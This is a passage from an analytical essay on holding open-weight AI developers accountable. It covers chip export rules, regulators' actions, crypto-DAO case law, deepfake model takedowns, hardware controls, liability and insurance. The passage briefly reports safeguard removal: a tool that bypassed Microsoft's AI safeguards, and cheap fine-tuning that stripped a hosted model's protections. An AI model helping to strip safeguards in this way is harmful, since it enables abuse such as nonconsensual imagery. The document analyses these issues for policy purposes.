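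The government has concentrated on computing power. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on chips in data centres outside China, send their data over the internet and get a trained model back.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips need a licence if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt, but exporters must report the sales.

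This could matter a lot to Moonshot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. The rule puts pressure on data-centre owners, who have buildings and customers and will want more chips next year.

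But the rule does nothing about copies of K3, and it isn't really a way to hold Moonshot to account. Nobody asks the company to explain its conduct, and it faces the same restriction whether or not it tests its models carefully. The rule also fits distributed development poorly, because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters, and a decentralised project with pseudonymous contributors may have no headquarters. A second article in Just Security argues more broadly that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when people on every continent are adapting and releasing models.

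### Italy and DeepSeek's app

Italy had more success with a Chinese company in 2025 because it acted against a service. On 28 January its data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. By then, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

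DeepSeek's weights remained on Hugging Face, so an Italian company could still download them and run the model on its own machines, or use a version that another firm hosted. That was a reasonable result for this complaint, because the Garante was worried about personal data going to China, and a local copy doesn't send any. If it had been worried about private details stored in the weights, the order would have achieved very little.

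DeepSeek later responded to a different Italian regulator, the competition authority. The authority opened a case in June 2025 because it thought DeepSeek was not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts, and closed it in January 2026 after the company promised better warnings. DeepSeek had earlier denied operating in Italy, but it evidently valued the Italian market enough to respond. A developer that only published weights would have less reason to do so. European product law may offer another route to accountability, since importers can sometimes be liable for a foreign maker's defective product.

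### Groups without a legal form

An enforcer looking into a volunteer project may find the group's website and chat room but no company that owns them. American courts have dealt with this in cryptocurrency cases, where developers sometimes tried to build services that no one was in charge of.

#### CFTC v. Ooki DAO

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members make decisions by voting with digital tokens. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a cryptocurrency trading platform through an ordinary company until August 2021, when they handed control to a DAO, later named Ooki. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, the two men told users that the transfer would protect the platform from regulation.

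In September 2022 the CFTC fined the founders and their old company $250,000 in a settlement and sued the DAO for offering trades without registering. It served the DAO by posting the papers in the help chat on the DAO's website and on its forum. Several industry groups objected that the DAO was software and could not be sued. Judge William Orrick ordered the CFTC to serve the founders too, as token holders. In December 2022 he ruled that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. Under California law, that is roughly a group of people who share a purpose and act under a common name, where fairness requires the court to recognise the group.

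Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, so in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment ordering it to pay $643,542, stop trading and close its website. The case is a weaker precedent than it looks because no defendant contested the main claims. Orrick also did not decide whether individual token holders would have to pay.

The CFTC argued that people joined the association by voting their tokens. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented because someone could then become liable for a group's offences just by taking part in its decisions. Such a rule would discourage people a regulator would want to vote, such as a member who supports complying with the law.

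#### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes different people's cryptocurrency, which makes payments hard to trace. In 2020 its developers gave up control of the core programs, so nobody can change them or switch them off. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars.

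In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The sanctions law allows the government to block foreigners' property, and the court held that unchangeable programs are not property because nobody can own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Prosecutors still pursued the developers. Roman Storm, one of the founders, went on trial in New York in July 2025. Prosecutors focused on what he and his partners had continued to run and profit from, including the website most people used to reach the programs. On 6 August the jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026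 prosecutors asked for a second trial in October on the two undecided charges.

A Dutch court had been stricter in May 2024, when it convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges held him responsible even though the programs ran by themselves, because he and his colleagues had designed them that way. Pertsev appealed.

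#### How far the comparison goes

An AI project with a common name, a shared fund and a way of voting might well count as an association like Ooki. That could cover the organisers of some decentralised training runs, particularly those that use tokens. But the two hobbyists and the volunteers who changed the health app's model never agreed to act together, so a court would have to deal with each separately.

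The Tornado Cash rulings are less closely comparable. *Van Loon* interpreted the word "property" in one sanctions law, and Storm's conviction depends on a licensing rule for people who transmit money. There is no equivalent licence for running a language model. The technology also differs, because everyone who uses Tornado Cash relies on the same programs on a shared network, while each copy of a model's weights works independently and its owner can change it.

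Enforcers can still use the distinction between code and a service. Even if nobody can recall a model, someone may run a website that offers it, maintain its download page or prepare the next version, and an order to that person can have some effect. The cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, in *America Should Out-Open China*, accepts that those who hold power should be accountable for it. It concludes that the law should protect developers who cannot control what their users do, and warns against forcing them to build central control into open systems. That is fair for what happens after release, but the Dutch judges also had a point, because developers decide when they design a system whether they will be able to intervene later.

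### Finding a pseudonymous volunteer

A pseudonymous account is often less anonymous than it looks. The host usually has an email address and the IP addresses used to log in, and sometimes payment details. An enforcer can ask a court to order the host to hand these over, then ask the email or internet provider for the customer's name.

Microsoft used a lawsuit to identify the people behind a tool that bypassed the safeguards on its hosted AI service. Others had used the tool to make sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in December 2024 and got a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Identifying them was easier because the group used Microsoft's servers and left traces there. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home leaves far fewer traces, and a careful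 uploader can conceal their identity with a throwaway email address and a service that hides their location.

This approach affects only people accused of a breach. Several American courts also require evidence of a real case before unmasking an anonymous speaker, to stop companies from using lawsuits to identify their critics. Hosts could help by keeping login records for a fixed period, since an investigator may arrive months after the upload.

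#### Identity checks for publishers

Lawmakers could instead require hosts to verify everyone's identity before letting them publish a model. This would cover a lot of activity that is hard to trace to a person, because so many downloads now come from individuals' accounts. But hosts would also have to collect identity documents from a huge number of people who had done nothing wrong.

South Korea had poor results with a similar rule, which from 2007 made large websites verify users' identities before letting them post comments. The communications regulator found that the share of abusive comments fell by less than one percentage point. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from one company, and the Constitutional Court struck down the rule the next year. Publishing a model takes more effort than writing a comment, so an identity check might deter more casual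 misuse, but a data theft would be just as harmful.

Software developers have also resisted identity checks. In August 2025 Google announced that Android app developers would have to verify their identity even to distribute apps outside its store. F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of open-source apps, said the requirement would end the project because it could not force its contributors to register. Google later promised a simpler account for students and hobbyists, and a way for experienced users to install apps from unverified developers.

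Some contributors have good reasons for using a pseudonym, such as living under a government that punishes the work, testing an employer's claims or avoiding a stalker. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, dropped their ban on pseudonyms in 2023 and now ask for a "known identity". A contributor can use an established pseudonym that others recognise, so the maintainers have someone to contact and a reputation to judge, but a court still wouldn't know whom to fine.

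Checking the people who download models would be even more damaging. According to another article in Just Security, export controls on open models would force developers to run such checks and destroy "the core of open access". Checking publishers instead leaves downloads unrestricted, but publishers who fail the check can move to a host in another country or share files directly. Criminals can also use stolen documents or pay someone else to register.

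A narrower rule would probably work better. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes larger online marketplaces collect names, addresses and identification from traders, but not from everyone who uses the site. A law on models could require verified details from publishers who earn money from their models or whose models pass a high number of downloads. Publishers could still use a pseudonym in public, and the host would hold the real name and disclose it only under a court order. Since downloads are concentrated on a few thousand models, this rule could cover much of the ordinary traffic while exempting most hobbyists.

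When only a few dozen people share a harmful model, enforcers will still depend on ordinary detective work, and they may have to act against its download page before they know who made the model.

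## Stopping harm once copies are in circulation

Taking down a model's download page lets an enforcer stop new downloads from that page, but everyone who already has the files can keep using them. A hosted model is much easier to deal with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update from every user by restoring the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published that August. OpenAI could stop distributing it at any time, but existing copies would still work.

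A company therefore can't undo the release of a model's weights, though it can publish a closed model's weights later. If a developer learns after release that a model is too dangerous, the framework by Tse and colleagues offers only "ecosystem-level responses", meaning action by hosts, cloud companies and others the developer doesn't control.

Even a developer who regrets a release can do very little to undo it. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that undressed women in photographs, withdrew it after a public outcry. Other people reverse-engineered the model and put it on GitHub. GitHub removed those copies, but *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, by Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, reports that several imitations were still on the site four years later.

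Removal can still make a model harder to find and run, though how much it helps depends largely on the model's size. Even with each of its 2.8 trillion weights compressed to half a byte, Kimi K3 would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, as much as 58 good consumer graphics cards have. Cutting off the companies that rent out access to K3 would therefore stop a lot of use. It would do less to stop the use of an image model, which fits on one card at home.

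### Image models of real people

The best evidence on removal comes from image models that people have fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Most of them use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small file of adjustments and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how easy these models were to get.

The researchers first collected the public details of every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. By December 2024 there were 34,439, downloaded 14.9 million times in total. They then took 15,349 variants of two popular open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, and judged from names and descriptions which depicted a real person. About 2,000 did, and 96% of those depicted women. The researchers also read the two hosts' rules and looked at how people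 made the models.

"Celebrity" was a loose term, since one subject had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, training a model takes 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. So when a host deletes a model, someone who wants it can often make a new one.

The researchers did not generate images, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how many of the models produced convincing or sexual pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but they had reason to avoid more explicit tags because Civitai banned sexual images of real people. The count also leaves out models that people share privately. Still, the models averaged about 430 downloads each, so deleting one from Civitai would probably leave a few hundred copies elsewhere.

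Civitai's ban applied to pictures on the site but did not clearly cover the models that made them, so uploaders could stay within the rules by advertising a model with respectable pictures. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it showed, but the researchers found nearly 200 models of real people there, with no mention of consent for any of them.

Civitai enforced some rules much better. The study found no models for making photorealistic images of children, and Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for child abuse imagery. This suggests that a host can keep a category of model off its public pages if it tries. It doesn't show that such models are rare, because people who make them tend to share them in more private places.

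Hosts could also act against uploaders. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, about half had uploaded only one. The rest had uploaded roughly 33,000 of the 34,439 models, and one account had uploaded 975. Banning the busiest accounts would probably slow the supply more than deleting models one at a time, though some owners would open new accounts. Gorwa and Veale found Civitai reluctant to do this.

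### How payment companies changed Civitai

On 22 May 2025 Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), called the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". According to LA Weekly, Civitai needed new partners because its card payment processor was uncomfortable with explicit AI images and was about to stop serving it. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. The threat to Civitai's income brought about the change within weeks, after critics had complained about the site for more than two years.

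Uploaders had a short time to retrieve their files before Civitai deleted them. Other users had already begun organising on Discord, a chat service, to save copies. By July they had put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

That is a lot of models, but only about a seventh of those Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Others must survive on home computers and smaller sites. The models that reappeared in the archive were also less convenient to find. Users had said on Reddit that they preferred Civitai because they could see at a glance what each model produced.

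Tensor.Art, a similar site, might have been a more natural place to host the models. But it too then restricted pornographic and celebrity models, at least temporarily, and blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Hugging Face sells services to businesses and probably had less to fear from payment companies, but it had a reputation to protect. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* pointed out that a group of Hugging Face executives had called nonconsensual deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" the year before.

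A year later, Hugging Face still hosted tools that could make sexual deepfakes. Many were on Spaces, web pages where people can run a model in their browser. The non-profit AI Forensics found evidence of moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Testers gave the most popular image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for the same picture topless. Seven of the nine produced it, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The group also set up its own Spaces. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and most of those asked the model to undress or otherwise sexualise someone.

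A Space is a service hosted on Hugging Face's own site, and the company can switch one off as easily as OpenAI can withdraw an update, so it can't use the irreversibility of open weights as an excuse for this. Two days after the audit came out, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter in which Senator Maggie Hassan asked what review Hugging Face had carried out before such a tool became public. It was the right question, but a senator acting alone can't force a company to answer.

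### Laws on models and laws on images

Most laws on sexual deepfakes apply to the pictures. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI. Since May 2026, sites that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The act covers images and videos, so it probably doesn't apply to a model that can make them. Another federal law, Section 230, protects hosts from most liability for what their users upload.

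Britain has gone further with the Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025. The bill set out an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Under such an offence, prosecutors do not have to find an image that a fine-tuned model produced before they act against someone who shares the model. A general image model would not count merely because someone could misuse it. A separate 2025 act made it a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

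A ban on possessing abusive models can also hinder safety work. Developers who test whether their model can produce child abuse images risk committing a crime if it does. In November 2025 British ministers proposed letting authorised testers carry out such checks.

In the EU, a 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise the sharing of intimate deepfakes by June 2027. The European Parliament voted in June 2025 to extend the criminal law to AI systems designed or adapted mainly for child sexual abuse. By July 2026 the EU was also moving towards a ban on apps that digitally undress people. Such a ban would work better against services with an operator, such as Grok or a Space, than against a file on somebody's computer.

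### What hosts can see and do

Besides reading a model's page, a host can scan or run the file, though doing that for thousands of uploads a day would be expensive.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host becomes liable for illegal content only if it knows about that specific content and doesn't act quickly. The test is supposed to spare hosts a detailed legal investigation of every upload. It works fairly well when a model's download page offers nude pictures of a named actress. If the page shows the actress clothed and doesn't mention nudity, the host has to guess what people want the model for.

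Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts could require evidence of consent before accepting any model of a real person. The uploader, who knows where the photographs came from, would have to supply that evidence. The rule would also block satire, because few politicians will consent to a parody, so it would need an exception for non-sexual models of public figures.

Hosts could also share a list of the hashes of models they have removed. The people who saved Civitai's models uploaded files they had downloaded, so many of the 5,000 copies on Hugging Face were probably identical to the originals. An automatic check against the list could have caught those. Anyone can defeat such a check by changing one byte, but many people wouldn't bother. However, if one host listed a model by mistake, the others would block it too.

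#### When hosts get it wrong

Hosting sites make mistakes in removing models often enough to matter. In 2023 Hugging Face removed two models that imitated Xi Jinping singing. Staff relied on a clause in the underlying software's licence that prohibited political uses, but 404 Media found that the site still hosted similar models of Joe Biden.

GitHub has made mistakes with ordinary software too. In 2020 the American recording industry demanded the removal of youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading videos. GitHub took it down, then restored it after a public outcry and legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to help other developers contest such demands. But a developer who files a formal objection under American copyright law has to give a name, so a pseudonymous volunteer may prefer to lose the project even if the complaint is wrong.

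Any duty on hosts should include giving reasons and hearing appeals. It should also depend on the host's size, since a volunteer who runs a small archive can't employ moderators.

#### Steps short of removal

Hosts often prefer making a model less convenient to use over removing it. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher, trained a language model on 4chan posts and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the feature that let visitors try it. Staff later blocked access altogether because they couldn't find a way to limit it to researchers.

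Other options include requiring a login, leaving a model out of search results and making people give contact details before they download it. Gorwa and Veale call asking for contact details "friction theatre" when nobody checks them. Such measures probably deter curious visitors but do little to stop someone with a particular victim in mind.

### App stores and payment companies

An app store sees the finished app and its advertising, and it can remove apps that offer to undress people. Removing these apps would help limit casual misuse by teenagers, who are more likely to install an app than to run a model themselves. It would not affect sites like Civitai, which people reach through a browser. Developers can also present a nudification app as an ordinary photo editor. If a store responds by banning anything that could be misused, it will remove some real photo editors too.

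A payment company can see who runs a site and how much customers pay, but not what users ask a model to make. Its main power is to stop serving the site. Lawmakers could require payment companies to do this after a court or regulator finds that the site supplies illegal tools. A site can avoid this pressure by taking cryptocurrency or by not charging.

The pressure on Civitai worked because the company needed income. It would not have worked on the uploaders, because people who give models away on a free site have no payments to cut off. Nearly all the uploaders were in effect volunteers. Users had tipped the makers of "Celebrity" models the equivalent of about $1,500 in total, or roughly 50 cents per uploader.

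Payment companies are also poor judges of what is lawful. Civitai's ban covered every depiction of a real person, so it removed even models of people who had agreed to be depicted. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported earlier that Stripe, a large payment company, refused to serve lawful adult performers while it handled payments for sites that produced nonconsensual images. Nobody outside these companies had any say in what they prohibited. In Bovens's terms, Civitai faced serious consequences without a proper hearing, much as Anthropic did in June 2026. Requiring a prior ruling would be slower but much fairer.

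### Clouds that run the models

Some cloud companies run a model for their customers, so they receive the prompts and produce the results. Others rent out machines and normally have no reason to look at what customers do with them.

OctoML provided the first kind: when Civitai's users typed a prompt on the site, OctoML generated the picture on servers it rented from Amazon. 404 Media found that OctoML executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". After that report, OctoML and Civitai introduced new measures against abuse. OctoML knew far more about the harm than Stable Diffusion's developers could, and it was able to refuse individual requests.

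A company that runs models should have much the same duties as any other deployer, including filtering illegal images, providing a way to report abuse and acting on what it learns. A narrower duty makes sense for companies that rent out machines. They could keep a record of who their customers are and cut off a customer when a court orders it. Requiring them to inspect everything their customers run would expose hospital records and unpublished research, and would remove a major reason for using open weights.

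People can avoid both duties by moving to a foreign provider or using their own computers. Rules for clouds would still have some effect on the use of a model the size of K3, because avoiding them means finding a great deal of hardware. With an image model, the rules would mostly affect people who use clouds for convenience.

### Controls built into chips

Running a model requires chips, so some researchers want to put the controls on hardware. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to weights drives people to use smuggled chips, foreign clouds and other options where nobody can check what they do. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also worries about countries that can't afford to train their own models and depend on open weights. Gomes proposes letting the weights circulate and governing the hardware instead.

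The design Gomes discusses most, FlexHEG, would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The hardware could then produce a signed statement, called an attestation, about what it had run, without revealing the model or the data. Gomes proposes three starting rules:

- Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set amount of compute.
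- The most capable models would run only on installations that the hardware had verified, to prevent unauthorised copies.
- Chips would have to confirm regularly that they were following the rules, and would lose some of their abilities if they did not.

A chip without an internet connection could use a licence stored on the device, which its owner would renew from time to time. Inspectors could visit sensitive sites, as they do under nuclear agreements.

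The second rule is hard to reconcile with open weights. If a model runs only where someone has authorised it, anyone can download it but they still need permission to use it. For the strongest models, this rule would surely restrict how people deploy them, although Gomes says none of the three rules would.

The first rule would miss most of the tampering that matters, because tampering takes little compute. Gomes cites an experiment that broke the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. A 15-minute LoRA run would also fall below any sensible compute threshold.

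#### Older chips

New rules would not apply to most chips that people already own. Gomes accepts this and points to the phase-out of leaded petrol, where new production met stricter standards while the old stock gradually disappeared. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip complied from today, older chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years.

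That would cover giant training runs well, because they need large numbers of recent chips. But nearly as many old chips as today would still exist, and a person needs only one to fine-tune an image model, so reducing old chips' share of the total would do little to prevent that kind of harm.

The technology isn't ready for the largest models either. Most secure computing today runs on ordinary processors, and in tests that Gomes cites, graphics chips were on average 12 times faster. Gomes considers existing methods workable for small models but not yet for the frontier models that the second rule is about.

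#### Civil liberties

A government that can limit chips remotely could use that power against journalists, opposition parties or companies it dislikes. Gomes proposes several protections against this. Several parties would have to approve any restriction, as with the locks on nuclear weapons. A public log would record each use of the power, the rules would expire unless renewed, and civil-society groups would have formal seats in the oversight body.

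These are sensible protections, but governments would have to agree to them and respect them. Lutnick needed only a letter to take two models away from everyone in June 2026, and with the wrong kind of chip control, an official could do the same to open-weight models on private computers. Requiring several countries to approve would make abuse less likely but would also slow the system in an emergency. Nvidia and TSMC, which dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips, would have to cooperate too.

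Chip controls could eventually help governments verify an agreement on very large training runs. They are a poor way to deal with the image models on Civitai, and they pose too great a risk to ordinary users to be justified for that purpose.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

Even when nobody can recall a dangerous tool, it may be possible to make it less useful. One example is EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that reportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue against computers whose owners had not installed the fix, and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. EternalBlue is still available in Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing security, but it doesn't work on computers with the fix.

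Capable open-weight models make delays in fixing software flaws more dangerous, because attackers need less skill and time to exploit a known flaw. A hospital that could once wait two months to install a fix may now have to do so within days. Regulators can identify software makers and hospitals, set deadlines for them and check the results, which is much easier than finding everyone with a copy of Kimi K3. This approach is hardest to apply to old devices whose makers no longer issue updates, and to small organisations with nobody to install them.

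Open weights can also help defenders, as they did for Hugging Face after the July break-in. Tse and colleagues write that the effect on overall risk depends on whether defences spread faster than attackers gain new abilities. Their framework makes society's readiness part of the decision to release, so the same model could be acceptable in one year and too dangerous in another. For biological threats, readiness includes whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers order.

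A software update can't protect a woman whose photographs are already online. She can ask sites to remove a deepfake, and services such as StopNCII let her hash the picture on her own device so that participating sites can block copies without being sent the picture. But a model can produce a new picture in seconds, and the old hash won't match it.

In many of these cases, though, it may be easier to identify the person who made the image than the model they used. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. The person who made such an image was quite likely a classmate, and a school or the police might identify them without knowing which model they used.

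## Making someone pay: liability, insurance and licences

The man whom the health app put in hospital has lost wages and owes medical bills. A regulator's fine won't help him, because the government keeps the money. The fines in the American AI safety laws are also small, and *Simple summary of AI safety laws* points out that damages for a serious incident would come separately, under existing liability law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California's legislature traded away liability provisions before passing S.B. 53. So he has to sue someone, mostly under rules that courts developed for physical accidents and manufactured goods.

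### What the victim has to prove

In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured him as a result. American courts often judge reasonable care by a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even after taking every reasonable precaution. Courts traditionally reserve this rule for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. Product liability lies between strict liability and negligence, because the victim has to show that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. In practice, many American courts decide whether a design was defective by asking whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to a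 negligence test.

If one company had trained the model and run the app, the man would have one defendant, and its records would show the conversation. But several people changed this model. To win against any of them in negligence, he would have to prove:

- that the app gave him the answer and that he relied on it
- which version of the model the app was running
- that this defendant caused the fault, or should have caught it
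- that the defendant should have foreseen this kind of harm

The case against the first hobbyist is fairly clear, though the hobbyist may be hard to find. The base model's answers usually included advice to ask a pharmacist, and the fine-tuned version's did not.

The company that trained the base model would reply that someone else removed the warning. American courts often excuse a manufacturer when a later change it could not have foreseen caused the injury. This defence is weak for a company that publishes weights, because it knows people remove safeguards. Still, the man would have to name something reasonable the company failed to do, such as fixing the dangerous drug combinations its own tests had found.

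He may be unable to tell which of two changes caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one of them hit a man in the eye. The victim could not prove whose shot it was, so California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that it wasn't his. A court might treat the two hobbyists the same way, but only if both had been careless and both could be sued.

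The claimant also has to answer the argument that bad advice is not a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and an American appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. The EU's highest court reached a similar result in a 2021 case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

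Courts may treat an app differently from a fixed text. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let her pursue claims against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether either company was liable.

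LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, has published a commentary arguing that developers should pay for harm their systems cause even when nobody can prove the danger was foreseeable, on the grounds that AI laboratories understand the risks best. Under that rule, the man would not have to prove foreseeability, the last item on his list. The argument is strong for companies that run extensive tests, but weak for a volunteer who compressed the model with a script and knew almost nothing about it.

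### Defendants who cannot pay

Winning a case is of little use if the defendant has no money. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause also have less reason to be careful, because they ignore the part of a loss they could never pay.

Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and that a $20,000 precaution would reduce the chance to 1%. Under strict liability, a firm that could pay in full and a volunteer with $50,000 face very different sums:

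| | Firm that can pay in full | Volunteer with $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability without the precaution | 2% × $10 million = $200,000 | 2% × $50,000 = $1,000 |
| Expected liability with the precaution | 1% × $10 million = $100,000 | 1% × $50,000 = $500 |
| Saving | $100,000 | $500 |

The firm spends $20,000 on the precaution to save $100,000. The same precaution would save the volunteer only $500, so a volunteer who thinks only about money would not take it, even though it prevents five times as much expected harm as it costs. A developer would need at least $2 million at stake for the precaution to pay for itself.

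Shavell found the problem somewhat milder under negligence, because a defendant who takes reasonable care owes nothing. The precaution easily passes the *Carroll Towing* test, so taking it would remove the volunteer's whole expected liability of $1,000, but that is still far below its $20,000 cost. The developer would now need $1 million at stake to have a financial reason to take it.

Anonymity has much the same effect as poverty. If a developer who could pay the full $10 million has only a one-in-ten chance of being identified, taking the precaution saves them just $10,000. Companies can also deliberately limit what they can be made to pay by releasing a risky model through a subsidiary that owns very little.

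The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, and many volunteers are careful because they take pride in their work. But it shows that raising the damages would not make a careless volunteer more careful, because someone who can pay only $50,000 would pay the same amount whether the court awarded $10 million or $100 million.

#### Insurance

Insurance could cover compensation that the volunteer couldn't afford to pay a victim. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, full cover would cost $200,000 without the precaution and $100,000 with it. An insured volunteer would have the same reason as the firm to spend the $20,000, provided that the insurer could check that the volunteer had done so. If it couldn't, it would charge volunteers the same whether or not they had taken the precaution, and they would lose the incentive to take it.

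Hardly any volunteer would buy this cover by choice, since it makes no sense to pay $100,000 to protect $50,000. If a law made insurance compulsory, the volunteer would need $120,000 for the premium and the precaution, and would almost certainly stop publishing.

A model that isn't worth its expected harm should arguably stay unpublished, but a compulsory premium would also stop some models that are well worth having. The benefits of free software go mostly to people other than its maker, so a model could earn its maker nothing and still be worth millions to the hospitals and small firms that use it.

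A foundation or a large host could buy a group policy instead, and let volunteers join if their models passed standard tests. This would probably work best for well-known projects, whose risks an insurer could study. The policy would not cover hobbyists who deliberately remove safeguards, because insurers generally exclude harm that a customer intends.

Insurers are still unsure how to price AI risks. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, while a few specialist insurers began to sell cover for them. Insurers particularly worry about one fault injuring thousands of customers at once. An open-weight model used in many products could cause that kind of loss, and the insurer would have no list of those products.

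#### Making someone richer liable

The law could make the app's maker liable instead of the volunteer. If that firm has $10 million, spending $20,000 on checks saves it $100,000. It can do the checks itself, pay the volunteer to do them or choose another model. It also has revenue from the app to cover the cost.

Making the base model's developer pay would produce the same saving only if the developer could take the precaution. The developer can fix faults in its own model before release but can't test a fine-tuned version that doesn't exist yet, so its only sure way to avoid paying for a bad modification is to keep the weights private. Neither approach helps when someone uses a free model to hurt a stranger and no business is involved. Gomes similarly argues that liability gives commercial actors an incentive but doesn't address non-commercial misuse.

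### The European Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) mostly follows the first approach and makes the business that sells the finished product pay. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It therefore doesn't cover Kimi K3's weights, which Moonshot published in July 2026, but it would cover a health app launched in 2027, even if the app used an older model.

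The directive treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet, and counts AI providers as manufacturers. A manufacturer pays for death, injury, and damage to private property or personal data, even if nobody proves it was at fault. It can't use its terms of service to avoid this liability, and a warning alone doesn't make an unsafe product safe, so a line in the app saying "not medical advice" would not rule out liability.

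#### Who answers for open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software on a public repository doesn't by itself count as placing it on the market, but charging for it does. So does collecting users' personal data in return, unless the purpose is to improve the software's security or compatibility.

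When a business builds free software of this kind into its product, the business, not the volunteer, is liable for any defect in that software. In the health app case, the man could sue the app's maker over a fault that the first hobbyist introduced, without having to find the hobbyist. The rule is sensible on Shavell's reasoning because it puts the cost on a firm that chose the model, could test it and was earning money from it.

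If the base model's developer supplied it commercially and the model was already defective, the man could claim the whole sum from either company, and the two could then argue about how to split it. Moonshot would find it hard to call the release of K3 non-commercial, since it sells hosted access and requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. A small software maker and its business customer may agree that the customer will bear the whole loss, but this can't reduce what the victim receives.

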